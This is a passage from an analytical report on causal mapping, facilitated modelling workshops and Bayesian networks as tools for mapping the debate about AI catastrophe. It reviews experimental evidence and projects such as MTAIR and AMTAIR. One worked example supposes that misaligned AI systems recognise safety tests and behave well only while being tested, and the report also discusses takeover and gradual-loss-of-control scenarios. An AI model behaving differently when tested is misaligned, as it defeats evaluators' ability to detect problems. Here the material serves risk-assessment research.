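The participants have the same beliefs in every row. But an official who saw only the first set of ratings would not learn that anyone worried about dependence, and one who saw only the second would miss the concern about hidden misalignment. Participants never rate competition between developers, because no link leads to it. Yet experts in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study put competitive dynamics among their top five risks. A facilitator who uses the Shetland rule should therefore add the starting points to the list by hand.

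### How much facilitators matter in practice

Few studies have observed facilitators closely. In *Expert and novice facilitated modelling*, Tavella and Papadopoulos (2014) compared one expert and two novices during a workshop for a local food network. The group used the Viable System Model, which represents the functions an organisation needs in order to survive, rather than a cause map. The expert and the novices behaved in largely similar ways, and Tavella and Papadopoulos conclude that participants can learn to run such workshops themselves. They also found differences, which they describe in terms of "internal versus external" facilitation.

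This is encouraging for groups that cannot afford an expert, but all three facilitators worked in the same workshop, so the study cannot show whether each would have produced the same model with a separate group. Facilitators who ask similar questions can also still merge different concepts.

Franco and Rouwette (2011) proposed a research programme but did not report an experiment. They wrote that, with few exceptions, "we know very little about what actually happens" in modelling workshops. Most published accounts were case studies, often by the people who had run the workshops. Franco and Rouwette recommended recording sessions and coding what people said, either in a few detailed cases or in laboratory experiments. Experiments in real organisations would be harder, because researchers would have to vary the workshop design and record the discussion across many groups. In a comment on i2Insights'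 *Improving facilitated modelling* (2023), a researcher reports that their team now measures effects as they occur during the workshop.

There appears to be no published test of whether two facilitators get the same map from similar groups. Comparing the two Thamesmead diagrams cannot answer this, because the groups had different jobs and only one met in person.

Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could randomly divide 60 volunteers into 12 groups and have four facilitators each lead three groups through the same question. Coders who did not know who had led each group would match the concepts across maps and measure the distances between the maps. Maps made with the same facilitator would differ because the groups contain different people. If maps made with different facilitators were even further apart, the extra distance would measure the facilitators' influence. Until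 someone does this, the claim that facilitators shape the map rests on the reasoning above and on practitioners' experience, and nobody knows how large the effect is.

### Pressure to conform

Better evidence exists on how group members affect each other. In *Different paths to consensus?* (2015), Franco, Rouwette and Korzilius studied 169 postgraduate students in 40 groups. They grouped students with similar scores for need for closure, which is a desire for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity. Each group had an hour to divide a sum of money among six community projects, such as a homeless shelter and a tourism bureau. The groups were supposed to base the decision on a map of how their objectives led to one another, and had no outside facilitator.

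Coders classified the discussions in 30-second segments. Groups with a high need for closure had fewer open conflicts and spent less time discussing their differences. They still reached about as much agreement as the other groups and were more satisfied with the process. Franco and colleagues also looked closely at four recordings. In groups with a high need for closure, a few people took the pen or flip chart and treated what they had written as settled. These groups then tended to abandon their maps and decide by a quick calculation or a simple rule.

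The agreement was more than politeness. Franco and colleagues had everyone divide the money privately before and after the meeting, and across all groups agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the task has no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether avoiding conflict led to worse decisions. The students' need for closure was also related to which degree they were taking. A good facilitator might have taken the pen away from the dominant members, but might also have come to dominate the group.

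Satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a workshop brought out people's disagreements. De Gooyert (2023) warns of an "illusion of productivity", in which people believe they achieve more by brainstorming together than by working alone and pooling the results. De Gooyert also notes that groups engaged in team building tend to avoid uncomfortable discussions, so sensitive issues never come up. At a workshop on AI risk, one such issue might be whether a participant's employer is making the danger worse.

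Convergence is also hard to interpret. Valcourt, Walters and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the efficacy of group model building workshops in an applied setting*, interviewed participants before several community workshops, turned the interviews into causal diagrams and compared these with the workshop models. They found that people were more closely aligned on factors, links and feedback in the workshops than in the interviews. Participants may have learned from one another, but a group that has to produce one model will look more united than the same people interviewed separately, even if nobody has changed their mind. To tell the difference, researchers would need to map each person's views again in private after the workshop.

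### Maps meant to produce commitment

Many practitioners would reply that the purpose of a negotiated map is to help a group act together, not to measure what its members believe. *Evaluating Facilitated Modelling Processes and Outcomes* argues that when people see their discussion represented in a model and an independent facilitator mediates, they become more confident in the strategies they have identified and more committed to carrying them out.

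A map built as a compromise works well when a group has to make a decision and then implement it. But people do not always distinguish such a map from a description of the problem itself. Andersen and colleagues cite Zagonel, a researcher who observed group model building closely. The group sometimes treated the model as a realistic picture of the policy problem, and sometimes as something it had constructed to make sense of its own organisation. A compromise can therefore easily end up in a report as a finding.

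The reply fails for most of the debate about AI catastrophe. Kokotajlo, Kulveit, Narayanan and their co-authors have no joint decision to make or shared plan to carry out. A negotiated map would commit them to nothing, and each compromise would hide something a reader wanted to know. For example, they might all agree to write "speed affects oversight" without a sign, which would hide the main contradiction between the takeover and normal-technology maps.

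The Shetland team similarly decided to leave its three maps unmerged, because the workshops were meant to inform the client and the participants did not have to agree on a single view. The client preferred to know which group each insight had come from. Points that came up in all three workshops carried more weight.

Some groups have to make a joint decision about AI. A government department might need to decide how much testing to require before a model's release, and its staff would have to enforce the rule. A negotiated map could help them, provided nobody later cited it as an estimate of the danger.

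Mappers have also used these methods for purposes other than building commitment. Ackermann and Eden (2005), in *Using Causal Mapping with Group Support Systems*, reflect on eight large engineering and construction projects for which the contractor planned to claim compensation, typically more than $20 million. The participants were witnesses, and the maps had to explain why the projects had gone wrong. The team kept detailed records of every part of the analysis. A workshop meant to document disagreement about AI needs similar records, showing who proposed each link, who objected and how the facilitator changed the wording.

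### Ways to limit the influence

One precaution is to publish the procedure in advance. Group model builders write "scripts", instructions for short activities that they combine into an agenda, and *Scriptapedia* is a public collection of them. With a published script, critics can see what the facilitator planned to do, and others can repeat the session. But the script does not determine which statements the facilitator will merge. Andersen and colleagues compare good facilitators to jazz musicians who respond to what others play.

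Research on scripts leaves open how much the facilitator influences the map. Tavella and Papadopoulos, in *Novice facilitators and the use of scripts for managing facilitated modelling workshops*, analysed the transcript of a workshop at a food cooperative in Copenhagen and described how scripts helped novices to manage it. Connolly and Doole (2024), in *An analysis of participants' introductory experience with causal loop diagrams (CLDs)*, used surveys and interviews to study how participants experienced two scripted workshops on water management in New Zealand. Neither study compares the maps that different facilitators produce from the same script.

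Letting participants type their statements anonymously helps junior people contradict their superiors. It would help less among AI risk researchers, many of whom could recognise one another's arguments. It also doesn't stop the facilitator from rewording what people type. A simple remedy is to keep every original statement visible next to the concept that replaced it.

Keeping individual maps alongside the joint one is probably the most useful safeguard. Suppose that, before a workshop, six of ten participants think faster deployment weakens oversight and four think it strengthens oversight. The joint map links the two with a minus sign, meaning that faster deployment weakens oversight. If nine participants draw a minus in private a week later, the discussion seems to have persuaded three of them. If the split is still six to four, the joint map shows a majority view or a compromise. An official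 would need the individual maps to tell these cases apart.

Two facilitators from opposed camps could run the workshop together, merging or rewording a statement only when both agreed. If they disagreed, both versions would stay on the map. This arrangement extends adversarial collaboration to the people who run the process, but nobody seems to have tested it for causal mapping. It also protects only the camps that the facilitators represent. A facilitator who fears an AI takeover and one who considers AI a normal technology might both overlook institutional dependence, so the participants should choose the outcome concept before anyone draws a link.

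A Delphi procedure avoids the meeting. In the first round, each person would send in a map. In the second, everyone would give a sign and a reason for each disputed link, and in the third they would read the anonymous reasons and could revise their answers. Nobody could dominate by talking or by drawing the map. The organisers would still choose the concepts and summarise the reasons, and participants would find it harder to discover that they meant different things by "oversight". Reporting the final split on each link, instead of pressing for agreement, would keep minority views visible.

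### Language models as facilitators

Language models already do some of a facilitator's work. Powell's workflow uses one to interview people, and Causal Map lists a project in which a model extracts causes and effects from documents and builds preliminary maps for people to refine. Leading a live group is different because the facilitator has to notice who has gone quiet and decide whether an argument is worth continuing. No published experiment appears to compare a language model with a human facilitator in a causal mapping workshop.

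A model would not necessarily be more neutral than a person. Panda and colleagues' two models agreed on fewer than half of the concepts in the same essay, and two models clustering the statements from a workshop might disagree just as much. Participants in a workshop on AI catastrophe also may not trust a system made by one of the companies whose conduct they are discussing, and those who think advanced AI might deceive its overseers have a further reason to object.

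Models could be useful in a more limited role. After the participants have typed in their statements, several models could each sort them into concepts, using published instructions. Where all the models put two statements together, the facilitator could usually accept the merger. Where the models' groupings differed, the facilitator would ask the people who wrote the statements whether they meant the same thing. The group could then spend its limited time on the doubtful mergers, although models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. Researchers could also rerun the sorting with a different outcome concept to see how much the clusters changed, though this would not reproduce the discussion, because participants asked a different question would have said different things.

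## Whether mapping improves judgment and decisions

Mapping takes a lot of participants' time, and a good facilitator costs money, so an official deciding whether to pay for it would want to know what participants gain. Their judgments might become more accurate, matching the facts or the right answer to a problem that has one. They might also overcome a known bias, so that something irrelevant, such as the wording of a question, no longer affects their choices. Researchers also measure how much participants agree at the end and how satisfied they are.

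A group can gain one of these benefits without the others. For example, people who aren't swayed by how a question is worded can still consistently choose a bad option, and a group can be satisfied with a decision that turns out to be a mistake. Most of the evidence is about agreement and satisfaction, because researchers can measure these in real projects where nobody knows the right answer.

### Drawing a map before choosing

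Describing the same facts as gains rather than losses often changes people's choices. Psychologists call this a framing effect. For example, a plan sounds better when described as saving 200 of 600 threatened jobs than when described as losing 400 of them.

In *Breaking the frame*, Hodgkinson, Bown and colleagues (1999) tested whether drawing a cause map protects people from being swayed by how a problem is framed. They gave final-year management students a detailed strategic problem with either a positive or a negative framing. Some students drew a cause map before choosing a strategy, and others drew it afterwards. The framing swayed the students who chose first but not those who mapped first. A second study found the same among senior managers working on a scenario close to a dilemma their own organisation faced.

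The students who mapped first also had to think about the problem for longer before choosing, and the extra thought may have been what helped. Wright and Goodwin (2002), in *Eliminating a framing bias by using simple instructions to 'think harder'*, reported that telling undergraduates to think harder also removed the framing effect. They found no framing effect among people with management experience. These respondents also cared about avoiding risk and creating new strategies, which the original task did not capture. They concluded that the experiments had not shown that framing is important in real strategic decisions or that mapping is a good remedy.

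Hodgkinson, Maule and colleagues (2002), in *Further reflections on the elimination of framing bias in strategic decision making*, rejected both conclusions. They described the "think harder" exercise as a decision tree, a diagram that shows each option with its possible outcomes, and denied that it was simpler than a cause map. They used Wright and Goodwin's own data to argue that the exercise had confused people without removing the framing effect.

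The original result for students still holds after this exchange, but it does not show that mapping caused the effect. To test that, researchers would have to give another group the same amount of time for a different exercise, such as listing reasons against their first choice. The two sides disagree about whether experienced managers have a bias to remove.

Simpler exercises are worth comparing with mapping because some of them reduce bias. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviewed 100 experiments on reducing bias. In one, asking people to consider the opposite of their first judgment stopped an initial figure from distorting their evaluations of employees. In another, a computer game that combined training with feedback reduced several biases for up to three months. Only two of the 100 experiments involved group decisions.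 The review left out more complex methods such as decision analysis, so it is more useful for finding alternatives to mapping than for judging whether mapping works.

In the AI debate, the timing of mapping may matter as much as the method. The students who chose first had already recorded their decisions, so the experiment cannot show whether mapping changes an existing view. Most people who write about AI catastrophe have held their views for years. An official new to the subject is more like the students who mapped first, and could draw a map before reading whether experts expect "a 90% chance of keeping control" or "a 10% chance of losing it". The map might make the official's choice depend less on that wording, but the choice could still be wrong.

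### Teams that build Bayesian networks

The best evidence on accuracy comes from BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi), a system developed by a team led from Monash University in Australia with money from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. In *BARD*, Nicholson, Korb and colleagues (2020) describe how a small group of analysts uses the system to build a Bayesian network. The analysts choose the concepts, draw the arrows, enter the probabilities, try out the network and write a report. At each step, they must work alone and publish an answer before they can see the others' answers, discuss them anonymously and revise their own. A facilitator can put together a group version.

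One of the training problems shows what the network adds. The probability that a swimmer has taken a banned drug starts at 1%. The drug test wrongly flags 2% of clean athletes and misses 5% of drug takers. A positive result on the first sample raises the probability to 32%, and a positive result on the second raises it to 96%. Her doctor then confirms that the swimmer has been taking a medicine that can cause a positive result. Because the medicine could explain both results, the probability falls to 49%.

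People find that last adjustment difficult, but a network with an arrow from the medicine to the test result makes it automatically. If the analyst had left out the medicine, the network would have stayed at 96%. Nicholson and colleagues explain that the calculations are correct if people supply the correct arrows, probabilities and observations.

*Individuals vs. BARD* (2020) reports the main test of the system. The researchers randomly assigned 256 people to use BARD in teams or to work alone. The 198 team members formed 25 teams of six to nine. The other 58 used Google's ordinary office software, received a general guide to good reasoning, and learned to calculate probabilities with pen and paper. Everyone had three problems to solve over five weeks.

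The first problem, about smoking and cancer, was fairly easy. The second required participants to see that one cause can explain away the evidence for another. For example, a wet lawn makes it more likely that the sprinkler was on, but learning that it rained lowers that probability. The third involved pieces of evidence that depend on each other, such as two medical tests that the same fault could make wrong. Markers gave points for correct answers and for the reasons behind them.

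The teams scored higher than the people working alone on all three problems, by 1.6, 2.2 and 1.4 standard deviations of the solo scores. IARPA's target for this stage was 0.25 on a similar scale. Over the whole experiment, the teams earned 41% of the available points and the people working alone earned 17%.

The same team had run two smaller experiments to separate the benefit of building a network from the benefit of seeing other people's work:

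| Experiment | What participants did | Comparison | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Built networks in teams and exchanged work | People working alone with office software | 1.4 to 2.2 |
| Networks only | Built networks alone | People working alone with Microsoft Word and general advice | 0.8 |
| Exchange only | Saw and rated other people's choices of concepts and arrows, then revised their own | Their own first attempts | 0.5 to 1.3 |

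In the exchange experiment, the researchers collected examples in advance and selected which ones to show participants, who believed they were seeing their own group's work. A real group might produce less useful examples.

### How much of the gain comes from the network

The main experiment did not include teams that worked without BARD. The researchers think it highly unlikely that such teams would have beaten the BARD teams, which seems right, but they might still have closed much of the gap. The facilitator of a BARD team could submit the best individual report, and about five members per team were active each week. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five people working alone will on average score 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. A team that always recognised its best report could therefore gain that much without using a network. Real teams often fail to recognise their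 best answer, so 1.16 is an upper limit on what such selection alone would add, but it is large compared with an effect of 1.4.

The full system had about twice the effect of building networks alone (1.7 on average compared with 0.8), which the researchers take as some evidence that working in groups helps. But people who built networks alone earned 48% of the available points, compared with 41% for the teams. The effect was larger in the team experiment because its comparison group earned only 17%, while the comparison group in the other experiment earned 32%. The participants also differed. Those in the experiment without teams worked in a laboratory and could earn large bonuses for good answers, which the researchers acknowledge may have raised their scores.

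About half the participants in each condition dropped out before the end, so those who remained may have been unusually able or motivated. Dropout would also be a problem in larger trials. IARPA had planned a bigger independent test of BARD and three other systems, but ended it early because so many of the volunteers, who were paid very little, left.

Some of the gain could have come from better presentation, because BARD prompts people to include items that they often forget and the markers rewarded full explanations. However, the experiment on networks alone suggests that this was not the main reason. The effect there rose from 0.8 to 1.4 when the researchers counted only the answers to the explicit questions. The markers in the main experiment also showed no sign of favouring BARD's format, as scores did not detectably change when the researchers disguised some BARD reports as ordinary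 ones and some ordinary reports as BARD ones.

The test problems are a more serious limit on applying the results to AI. Every problem had a right answer, and BARD's developers had chosen problems ideally suited to Bayesian networks. The text also supplied all the probabilities, so participants had to work out the structure but did not have to judge how likely anything was. The researchers say that future tests should make participants estimate the probabilities.

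They had also expected BARD's advantage to grow as the problems became more complicated. It grew slightly in the second problem and not detectably in the third, so the experiment gives little reason to think the benefit increases with difficulty.

Even so, *Individuals vs. BARD* showed, encouragingly, that after two hours of compulsory online training and some optional seminars, non-experts could build networks that helped them draw correct conclusions from what they had read. The networks did the calculations for them but could not correct mistakes in the information they entered.

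### What group model building changes

Group model building has a much longer record in real organisations. *Engaged Decision Making* (2024), by Rouwette and Franco, two of its practitioners, summarises the evidence. A 2002 review by Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom covered 107 projects. A later review by Scott, Cavana and Cameron covered another 26 from 2001 to 2014 and found that researchers were measuring effects more often, rather than only describing individual cases. Overall, participants reported better communication and more learning, agreement and commitment to the results.

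In 88 of the 107 projects, however, the evidence came mainly from the observations and reflections of the people running them. Rouwette and Franco warn that such reflections are not reliable evidence on their own, and that participants struggle to distinguish what they experienced from what changed. They also note that hardly anyone publishes a failed project. They searched for studies from 2000 to 2020 that had checked whether modelling workshops achieved their aims and found only 12, 11 of them about group model building.

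There is even less evidence for mapping in the SODA tradition. A review of about 200 published applications from 1989 to 2018 found only 19 that used workshops where participants helped build the map, and it did not report what those workshops achieved. The method may still work, but an official who wants to run a SODA workshop on AI risk would have to rely on case studies or on evidence about a related method.

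Some studies compare participants' views before and after a workshop. In seven group model building projects, Rouwette and colleagues found changes in participants' attitudes and intentions. Participants' models also tend to become more alike, as Valcourt and colleagues found in their community workshops. Rouwette and Franco therefore cautiously conclude that the methods have evidence behind them. Before-and-after studies can show that something changed, but they can't show that the model caused the change, because participants also spent several hours together with a skilled outsider, working on a problem they cared about.

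The kind of group may matter too. McCartt and Rohrbaugh sent questionnaires to participants in 26 decision conferences, workshops in which managers use a model to compare options. A team's openness to change predicted the reported benefits better than any feature of the method or the setting. Teams that are willing to change their plans may get more out of any well-run meeting. They may also be more likely to agree to a workshop, which would make published results overstate the method's benefits.

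### Two experiments with no overall benefit

A comparison group helps separate the effect of the model from these other influences. *Is Group Model Building worthwhile?* (McCardle-Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues, 2009) compared 13 groups of business students that built a model with 13 groups that held an ordinary meeting. Each group had five members, who played the managers of the *Saturday Evening Post*, an American magazine with falling profits. Each manager knew things about one department that the others did not. The modelling groups had a facilitator, a whiteboard and a flip chart, while the ordinary groups had one member as chair and could use only pen and paper. All the groups had an hour.

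The students who had built models rated the discussion no more highly and were no more satisfied. McCardle-Keurentjes and colleagues also ran each group's decision through an existing simulation of the magazine's finances, and the modelling groups' decisions did no better.

McCardle-Keurentjes and colleagues suggest several explanations. The modelling groups had to learn an unfamiliar method, which may have left them little time to compare policies. The case contained only one major feedback loop, which may have been too simple for a model to help or too hard for students to use in an hour. The experiment was also small, with 13 groups on each side. It was likely to detect a difference in decision quality only if the difference was about one standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

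Participants with a moderately experienced facilitator were more satisfied than those with a less experienced one, and felt that the discussion had been more rational and inclusive. But there were only five facilitators, two of them moderately experienced, so these differences may reflect the facilitators' personalities rather than their experience. The quality of the groups' decisions did not differ significantly with the facilitator's experience.

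A later experiment tested the diagram itself. McCardle-Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues (2018), in *Potential benefits of model use in group model building*, used the same magazine and compared four conditions:

- Some participants received the minutes of a meeting, without a diagram.
- Others built a causal loop diagram.
- A third group received a finished diagram.
- A fourth group received a finished diagram and all the information about the case.

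The diagram had no effect on how much weight participants gave to critical information, how well they understood the structure of the problem or how confident they were. *Potential benefits of using a causal loop diagram in group model building*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the 93 participants were all third-year students, who worked alone while imagining that they belonged to a group. If the four conditions were about equal in size, a comparison between two of them had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least about 0.8 standard deviations. Because participants worked alone, the experiment could not test whether a diagram helps people exchange information, which practitioners consider one of its main uses.

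Among the students who built their own diagram, those who understood the problem better also tended to be more confident and to give more weight to critical information. This could help in real meetings, where people often listen to whoever sounds most certain. But it is a correlation within one small part of an experiment that otherwise found nothing, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

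The contrast with BARD suggests that people may benefit more from having a computer work out what their map implies than from drawing it. A student with a causal loop diagram has to trace a policy's consequences by hand, whereas a Bayesian network calculates them. The experiments can't confirm this explanation because they differ in too many other ways, including the training, the time available and the kind of problem. If the explanation is right, a workshop on AI risk should leave time for calculating what the map implies as well as building it.

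### When the majority is wrong

Evaluations of group model building usually treat increased agreement as a success. But if the aim is to find out what is true, more agreement may not help a group and can even hurt.

Suppose three people estimate what share of an AI system's mistakes its human overseers will catch, and the true figure is 50%. They guess 60%, 70% and 80%, so their errors average 20 percentage points. After a discussion, all three settle on 70%. They now agree, but their errors still average 20 points. If the most forceful person had persuaded the others to say 80%, they would agree just as much and be off by 30 points. Another group that guessed 30%, 50% and 70% would disagree more, but its average guess would be right.

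Following the majority helps only if people are more often right than wrong. If 11 people answer a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right about 25% of the time. Nobody knows which case applies to a question such as whether faster deployment weakens oversight. Discussion also makes people's answers less independent, so a large majority after a workshop is weaker evidence than the same majority among people who have never met.

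A group may agree because its members are missing the same information. Social psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which each person has some facts that the others lack. For example, three officials might be considering whether to deploy an AI system quickly. All three know the same two facts in favour, and each knows a different fact against. If every fact counts equally, each official sees two reasons for speed and one against, so they all favour quick deployment before they meet. If they share everything they know, they will find three reasons against and two in favour. On a questionnaire that measured only agreement, the group would get full marks at the start and perhaps lower marks while it was discovering its mistake.

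Agreement is better evidence of improved judgment when participants can name what changed their minds and an outsider would find it relevant. For example, four participants in a workshop might reverse a link after a colleague describes an audit that found more errors after a rapid rollout, and someone else could check that audit. The joint map would look the same if they reversed the link because the meeting was running late. Researchers who evaluate workshops could therefore record the reason for each change as well as the number of changes.

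The fisheries studies tested merged maps by their agreement with specialists. This test has the same weakness, although people who study fish populations can at least check some of their beliefs against surveys and catches.

### Judgments about AI catastrophe

Help with consistency is the benefit that carries over most directly from the BARD experiments, and researchers can measure it even when they do not know the right answer. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, but also thinks that oversight has a 50% chance of failing, and that the chance of catastrophe is 40% if it fails and 1% if it does not. The last three figures imply a risk of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 20.5%. A network would expose this conflict immediately. It would not show whether the person should raise the 10% or lower one of the other figures, and two people could each become consistent and still disagree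 widely about the risk.

A network is less helpful when experts dispute its structure. Suppose an AI system has a 20% chance of being misaligned. It takes a safety test that an aligned system passes 98% of the time and a misaligned one passes 10% of the time, and then takes a second test of the same kind. One expert thinks that misaligned systems cannot recognise tests, so the two results are independent once one knows whether the system is misaligned. Another thinks that half of all misaligned systems recognise every test and always behave well during it. If the system passes, the two experts should reach these conclusions:

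| Expert's view | Chance of misalignment after one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned systems cannot recognise tests | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Half of them recognise every test | 12.3% | 11.6% |

The second pass strongly reassures the first expert but adds almost nothing for the second expert, who thinks a system that recognised the first test would recognise the second too. Participants faced the same kind of dependence in BARD's third problem, but the text told them how the pieces of evidence depended on each other. Here, the experts disagree about that dependence, which makes their answers differ by a factor of about 45 after two passes. Software would calculate both answers correctly. A map would help the experts locate their disagreement, but they would need evidence from outside the map to settle it, such as experiments on whether AI systems behave differently when they recognise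 a test.

Feedback on judgments about AI catastrophe is also scarce. After each of the first two problems in the main BARD experiment, participants could attend a seminar that explained a model solution, so they could learn from their mistakes before the next problem. Nobody can provide a model solution for whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. This makes it hard to know whether people were right to hold firm when their views changed little, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, or whether any larger change was an improvement.

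Researchers could still test mapping on shorter-term questions about AI. For example, they could ask forecasters whether organisations that adopt an AI system quickly will catch fewer of its errors over the next year than organisations that adopt it slowly. They could randomly assign groups to hold an ordinary discussion, think of reasons against their first answer, draw a cause map or build a Bayesian network, with equal time for each. Scoring the forecasts a year later would measure accuracy, which a satisfaction questionnaire does not, and comparing the groups would show whether mapping improves forecasts more than discussion or considering counterarguments does.

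The experiment would need about 64 groups per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two methods. With five people per group and four methods, that makes 1,280 participants. There may not be enough willing AI specialists, so most participants would probably have to be students or experienced forecasters. If a method improved their forecasts for the next year, it would be worth trying on longer-term questions. However, forecasters who are good at predicting what organisations will do next year can still be wrong about how AI could escape human control.

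## Maps of the AI risk debate made so far

Since 2019, several groups have mapped the debate about AI risk or built software to do so. None appears to have tested experimentally whether its maps help anyone. The efforts differ in whose beliefs they record, who chose the concepts, and whether a reader can still tell one person's view from another's.

### One diagram for a whole debate

In 2019, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published a diagram that links hypotheses about AI alignment and briefly explains some of the field's main cruxes. Cottier and Shah chose the hypotheses, and the diagram shows how they bear on one another but not who believes them. A newcomer can use it to learn what researchers argue about, but not where two particular researchers disagree. It has no probabilities or weights, so readers can't use it for calculations.

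The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) set out to extend this diagram and turn it into a model that could produce probabilities. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the team, which began with a year's funding from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. As the summary report *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) explains, they worked from an extensive literature review and discussions with experts. They divided the map into modules, each with its own concepts and arrows. The main ones cover:

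- analogies and prior beliefs, such as what human evolution suggests about how AI might develop
- paths to high-level machine intelligence, including progress in hardware
- takeoff, meaning how suddenly capabilities would grow and whether AI would improve itself
- learned optimisation, the possibility that training produces systems with goals of their own
- safety research, and whether it would make such systems safer
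- failure modes, which include both a takeover by misaligned AI and a "creeping" loss of control in which nobody seizes power

The last module can include the threat models of both *AI 2027* and *Gradual Disempowerment*. But while an arrow on a cause map means that one thing causes another, an arrow on MTAIR's map means that information about one claim should change one's estimate of another, whether or not the first causes the second. For example, the module on analogies informs the debate about takeoff, although nothing about human evolution will make AI develop faster. This suits a forecaster, but an official who read every arrow as a cause might try to influence an outcome by changing something that is only evidence about it. The arrows also never form loops, so the map cannot show the self-reinforcing process that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

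The map captures only some of the differences between people's views. The team drew disputed claims as separate items so that users could eventually assign their own probabilities to them, but every user would have the same items and arrows. The team expected people to disagree about the items and arrows too, and asked readers to point out missing cruxes.

### What became of MTAIR's numbers

The team planned to fill in the map with data and experts' probabilities, then run it many times with randomly drawn values. A funder could then have used it to estimate, for instance, how the value of a research programme would change if hardware improved faster than expected.

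Before collecting probabilities, the team wanted to know whether experts used terms the same way. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* points out that a forecast of when high-level machine intelligence will arrive is not much use if the respondents define it differently or reject the concept. The team tried pile sorting, a technique from sociology and anthropology. The expert receives cards with terms from AI safety, groups them however seems useful and explains the choices aloud. Experts can add cards or put copies of one card in several groups, and the interviewer asks what each term means to them and whether others would agree.

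This could have shown early on that two people meant different things by "loss of control". But the team had tried it only internally and had found no clear way to summarise the results other than through long qualitative discussions. The next steps depended on feedback. No results from outside experts appear to have followed.

A probability did arrive in 2023, by a shorter route. *A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents an MTAIR model that follows a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith instead of the project's own map. Carlsmith's argument has six steps, roughly as follows:

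1. It becomes feasible to build AI systems that can plan and that understand their strategic situation.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use.
4. Some misaligned systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. They go on to disempower humanity permanently.
6. This amounts to an existential catastrophe.

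Multiplying the six probabilities gives the risk. The modellers used estimates that Open Philanthropy had already collected from reviewers of Carlsmith's report. The median reviewer's figures implied a 9.15% risk. The model gives no result for a few reviewers, because they were reluctant to accept the six steps. They disagreed with the structure of the argument. A mapper would particularly want to record that disagreement, but the model cannot represent it.

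Participants at a workshop on the model found other gaps. An AI might take over through manipulation and economic pressure, or after people had legitimately given it power, and the model's stage with $1 trillion of damage did not fit these scenarios well. They also thought that the model's focus on power-seeking AI left out catastrophes that don't involve one. MTAIR's original map included a gradual loss of control, but the numerical model does not.

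The model also seems to contain an aggregation artifact. To show how much experts differ, the modellers fitted a curve to the reviewers' answers for each of the six steps and combined the curves. On the combined curve, an expert has a 50% chance of putting the risk below 1%, which is hard to reconcile with a median of 9.15%. This probably happens because the calculation mixes one reviewer's answer to one step with another reviewer's answer to the next.

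Suppose half the reviewers give each of the six steps a probability of 0.9, and the other half give each step 0.3. The first group then puts the risk at 53%, and the second puts it at 0.07%. If a computer picks one of the reviewers' answers at random for each step, only one draw in 64 comes to 53%, and the median draw is about 2%, which no reviewer believes.

### Networks extracted by language model

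MTAIR relied on people to read the literature and draw the map. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, describes AMTAIR, an attempt to automate this. AMTAIR uses language models to turn a text into a Bayesian network in two stages. First, a model lists the claims and the influences between them. The software then generates a question for each probability the network needs, and in the second stage a model looks for the answers in the text. A person can check the structure before the probabilities are added.

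A yes-or-no claim with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and most texts don't provide them all. According to the thesis chapter *AMTAIR*, the system fills gaps by assuming as little as possible, which for a yes-or-no claim would normally mean 50%. A reader could mistake that number for the author's opinion, and a 50% chance of an AI takeover is hardly a neutral assumption. Turning words into numbers is also risky. In a demonstration, the statement that people "usually" don't run the sprinkler when it rains became a 1% chance that the sprinkler is on, though many people would say "usually" when they meant 80% of the time.

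To check the method, two people with experience in formal logic separately extracted networks from a 2022 paper on how near-term AI could add to existential risk. They each needed four to six hours, while AMTAIR took less than two minutes. The two people found very similar structures, but some of their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. An appendix, *The Validation Frontier*, gives more figures:

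| Comparison | Structure | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| The two people with each other | About 85% overlap on the main causal relationships and 70% on concepts | Correlation of about 0.6 |
| AMTAIR with people | F1 score of about 0.75 to 0.80 on well-structured arguments, and about 20% worse on blog posts | Within 0.15 of expert estimates in 70% of cases |

It is unclear how reliable these figures are. The appendix does not report how many texts or links they come from, and the chapter on the system describes comprehensive validation as future work and discusses what it "would likely reveal". An error of 0.15 at each step also compounds over a long chain. Six steps with a probability of 0.85 each give a combined probability of 38%, but six steps of 0.7 give 12%.

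The agreement between the two extractors suggests that one paper had a fairly clear structure, but it does not show that people who disagree about AI share a structure. In *Discussion*, another chapter of the thesis, Meyer predicts that a formal comparison of experts' models would find more agreement about causal structure than about probabilities, but does not carry out the comparison. Some reviewers objected to Carlsmith's six steps, which is a small piece of evidence against this prediction. AMTAIR keeps each text's network separate, so someone else could test the prediction. They would first need to ask each text's author whether the network represented their views, a check Meyer does not report.

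Meyer also shows how a network could inform policy, using the example of a rule requiring developers to obtain a safety certificate before deployment. Meyer guesses that this would cut the chance of a misaligned system being deployed from 70% to between 10% and 20%, which lowers the network's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from about 5% to about 1.2%. In a chain like Carlsmith's, the estimated risk falls in proportion to the guessed probability, so the network adds little to the guess. It would add more if certification also had side effects, such as making officials trust certified systems too much.

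Meyer first thought that experts failed to coordinate mainly because they talked past one another. By the thesis's *Conclusion*, Meyer had decided that deep disagreements about values and acceptable risks would remain even with perfect communication, and that tools could clarify these disagreements but not resolve them.

### Several world models side by side

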